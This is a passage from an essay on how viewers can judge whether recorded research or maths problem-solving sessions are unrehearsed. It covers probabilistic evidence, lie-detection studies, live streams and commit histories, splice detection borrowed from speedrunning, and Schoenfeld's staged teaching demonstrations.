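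Several signs together are weaker evidence when one tends to come with another. Before people who stage videos learn to fake long debugging, it is four times as common in unrehearsed videos as in staged ones. If visible confusion were equally strong evidence and independent of debugging, a viewer who saw both could be 94% sure the video was unrehearsed. But someone who plants a bug will probably also act puzzled by it, so the second sign may add almost nothing.

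A viewer's confidence also depends on how common they assume unrehearsed recordings are. If nine out of ten are unrehearsed, a viewer who sees long debugging can be 97% sure that the recording is unrehearsed, or 92% sure once people who stage recordings imitate long debugging. In alignment, the best-known maker volunteers information about his own staging, so a viewer who starts by assuming that half of recordings are staged is probably too suspicious.

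Perhaps the best sign that a session is unrehearsed is a mistake the narrator never notices. Someone who plants a bug presumably wants credit for finding it on camera. Leaving it unmentioned in the published code earns them no credit, and they look careless if a viewer finds it. So the fault that MadHatter seems to have found in Nanda's learning-rate schedule is strong evidence that Nanda hadn't rehearsed or polished the session. It isn't evidence of how he chose the problem or what else he might have held back.

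### Judging the narrator's manner

Viewers may also go by whether the narrator's surprise seems real, though research on lying suggests this is a weak guide. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled results from 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe people.

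When judges who heard equal numbers of truths and lies decided that someone was lying, they were right 56% of the time. If the same applies to research recordings, a viewer who thinks a recording is 50% likely to be staged should raise that to 56% on feeling that the narrator is acting. Long debugging is about equally informative once people who stage recordings have learned to fake it.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to research recordings. The typical statement in them lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger. A research recording may last three hours, and many viewers have watched the narrator before. Keeping up an act for that long must be harder, but a narrator who stages the work doesn't have to tell any lies, only pause before doing something they have already done.

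Familiarity with a narrator may not do much to help viewers spot staging either, if they mostly learn to like the person. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. A relaxed, friendly narrator might stage a good deal without viewers noticing.

Viewers who rely on ordinary instincts about liars could distrust the narrator who prepared least. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), and unrehearsed research makes most people look incompetent now and then.

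A viewer who knows the subject can judge by the researcher's choices rather than the narrator's manner. Suppose a model has 12 attention heads in a layer and only one matters. A researcher who opens that one first without giving a reason may have been lucky, but if this keeps happening, they have probably seen the answer beforehand.

### Checks that are harder to fake

Evidence is more reliable when it would have been difficult or expensive for the maker to arrange. The checks below run roughly from hardest to easiest to fake. Nobody seems to have tested them on research recordings, so the order is a matter of judgment.

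| Check | What it guards against | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer sets the problem during a live session | Choosing a convenient problem, rehearsing | Ask a friend to pose as the viewer |
| The researcher streams live without cuts | Editing | Rehearse beforehand |
| The researcher releases every session in a series announced in advance | Selective release | Try the problems privately before announcing the series |
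| The researcher announces the question beforehand | Changing the question to suit the result | Solve it before announcing it |
| The researcher publishes a commit history, a dated series of saved versions of the code | Hiding or reordering steps | Change the dates, or repeat rehearsed steps |
| The researcher publishes code that others can run | Inventing results | Stage everything except the result |

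A live stream is hard to fake if the researcher answers the chat, because a recording can't include answers to questions viewers have just asked. But an uncut stream is no evidence against rehearsal, since the researcher could have practised the work beforehand.

Announcing a question in advance has a similar weakness, since it gives the researcher time to practise. Its main use is to make failures visible. If someone announces ten questions and posts five videos, viewers can see that five are missing and work out a range for the success rate as above.

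Commit histories are weaker evidence of when work was done than they seem, because Git, the software most programmers use to track versions of their code, lets people set the date on each version themselves. Uploading each version to a public site during the session is better, because other people can download it at the time and the site can keep its own record of when it arrived.

Runnable code ranks last as evidence that a session was unrehearsed, because a completely staged session can also end with a working program. It is still useful for other reasons, and MadHatter needed it to test the learning-rate schedule.

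These checks work best together. A researcher who streams at an announced time, on a problem a viewer has just supplied, has little chance to choose, rehearse, edit or withhold the work. Being filmed can still change how the researcher works, as when Matuschak felt hurried while stuck on a stream, and a live audience probably makes this worse. Measuring this effect requires comparing filmed work with ordinary work, for instance by checking the commit history to see whether the researcher changes approach as often on days without a camera.

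Taking problems from viewers also has a cost, because they no longer see which question the researcher would have chosen.

### Problems from the audience

Alan Schoenfeld used something like the first of these checks in his mathematics classes. He challenged students to find difficult problems and offered to try one at the start of each class. According to the AFT article, the problems were occasionally hard enough that students saw him flounder. In *Cognitive apprenticeship*, Matuschak is unconvinced by most case studies of teaching inspired by that idea, but makes an exception for Schoenfeld, who deliberately takes on difficult problems he doesn't know how to solve.

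Schoenfeld's students were probably good at setting problems, since many students would enjoy stumping their teacher. Fans might be less eager to stump a researcher. But even a student could have brought a problem Schoenfeld already knew. He also floundered only occasionally. Experts often solve unfamiliar problems without much trouble, so a smooth session doesn't prove that it was rehearsed.

The same thing would be easy to arrange in interpretability. A colleague could train a small model on a task of their choosing and give it to the researcher at the start of a stream without saying what the task was. Viewers would see the researcher's investigation from the start, and the colleague could say at the end whether the researcher had explained the model correctly.

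David Butler does something similar in writing. In a 2019 post on a University of Adelaide blog, he explains that he tweets his thoughts while solving puzzles other people have posted. He leaves his mistakes up and replies with how he resolved them. He wants people to see that maths is messy, because puzzles tend to have clever, simple solutions, and people often share only those. Some of his threads run to hundreds of tweets.

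His readers didn't always understand what he was doing. Some took his rhetorical questions as requests for help, and others told him off for missing an easier method. He asks people not to give him ready-made answers, but welcomes questions about why he did something, or half-formed thoughts from others who haven't solved the puzzle either.

Butler's threads also show the limits of letting others set the problem. He began one by saying that he had done the puzzle before but couldn't remember how. In another he warned readers of a gap of several hours because he would soon go to bed. Someone could work out the answer during such a gap and type it up the next morning as a sudden idea. Butler disclosed both the earlier attempt and the gap, but readers have to trust that he did no other preparation without telling them.

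One of Timothy Gowers's real-time recordings covers an elementary geometry problem that looks easy but is very difficult, and it has six parts of about an hour each. Recordings like this are unusual. Whoever compiled the Learning Subwiki page found plenty of people programming live but nobody doing mathematics live. The closest examples they could list included written logs, one of them by Gowers.

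Viewers mostly have to take Gowers's word that he hadn't already solved a problem. He is unlikely to be deceiving them, since a Fields Medalist has little to gain from pretending to struggle with geometry. The six-hour length also helps, because a faked struggle could be much shorter. A series can provide better evidence if the maker posts each part before recording the next, because they then commit publicly to an attempt without knowing how it will end.

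Gowers also tried a more open method in January 2009, when he asked on his blog whether readers could solve a hard mathematical problem together just by posting comments, with the creative process on display (Scientific American). Nobody can rehearse such a discussion alone, because they don't know what the others will write. But people still choose which thoughts to post, so readers see less of any one person's thinking than they would in a video.

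### Looking for cuts

Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, have a lot of experience with misleading recordings. Players who claim a leading time usually have to submit a video. One way to cheat is to play the game in sections and splice together the best attempt at each. Reviewers look for breaks in the music or background noise, and for details in the game that don't match across a suspected cut. A spliced run may consist entirely of real play, even though nobody played the whole game that well in one attempt.

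These checks work partly because a game behaves in much the same way for everyone, and the people checking have seen many honest runs. Research has no standard run to compare with, but it does have some equivalents of the background music. Notebook programs such as Jupyter number each block of code when it is run, counting up by one each time. If the last block before a cut is number 14 and the next one shown is number 19, the researcher ran code four times in between. A cheat could hide this by restarting the notebook, which resets the count.

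Most cuts in a research recording are innocent, because few viewers want to watch a model train for 20 minutes. The maker can prevent suspicion by leaving a clock on screen or adding a caption with how much time is missing and what happened in it.

### What a staged demonstration is good for

Schoenfeld also gave demonstrations that were much closer to staged. To introduce a rule of thumb, he solved problems that suited it. The AFT article reprints one of these, about two polynomials with the same coefficients in opposite orders, such as x² + 5x + 6 and 6x² + 5x + 1. The task is to find how their roots (the values of x that make each polynomial zero) are related.

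He starts by saying that he has no general procedure. He tries the quadratic formula, finds it suggestive but can't see where to take it, and says he may have to try something else. Then he picks polynomials that are easy to factor. The first one above has roots −2 and −3, and the second has −1/2 and −1/3, so each root of one is 1 divided by a root of the other. After another example gives the same pattern, he goes back to what a root is. If r is a root of P(x) = ax² + bx + c, then putting 1/r into the reversed polynomial Q gives

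Q(1/r) = c/r² + b/r + a = (c + br + ar²)/r² = P(r)/r² = 0

so 1/r is a root of Q. The same argument works for longer polynomials.

Schoenfeld's lesson has several signs of unrehearsed work, including a false start and some open doubt. But he had picked the problem because trying simple cases would work, so he must have known roughly how it would go. It is still a good lesson. He finishes by reviewing the solution and pointing out the two steps that mattered, which were choosing examples he could factor and asking what it means for r to be a root. A researcher who has only just found an answer may not know yet which steps mattered.

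Schoenfeld found that students who learned rules of thumb like this one became significantly better at solving problems. But students can't learn from the demonstration how often the rule fails. A student who saw only examples like this might expect simple cases to reveal a pattern within a few minutes, and give up too early when they don't. To correct this impression, Schoenfeld used problems that students brought him, so that they would see an expert's methods fail.

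An edited recording can be open about what it leaves out. In his notes, Matuschak likes the idea of an "abstracted replay", a recap that highlights the critical decisions. Teachers and students can each make one and compare them. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers (2026) wants proofs to show where their ideas come from, instead of introducing definitions that become useful only much later. Such a proof can leave out the unproductive work and still address much of Medawar's complaint.

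Admitting to staging takes little effort. In 2020, Olšák shared a written log of his thoughts while solving a problem from a mathematics olympiad shortlist. He said he had "cheated a bit" because he had at first wrongly thought the problem was solved, but that the log should still work as a demonstration. Researchers could add a similar note to a recording, saying how long the original session was, what they had rehearsed, and how many other sessions they had left out.

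A ten-minute edit of Nanda's 2022 session might teach debugging better than the original. It could show the loss spikes, skip his search, and go straight to MadHatter's correction. Viewers would learn the probable cause, but they would also think that finding it takes a few seconds.
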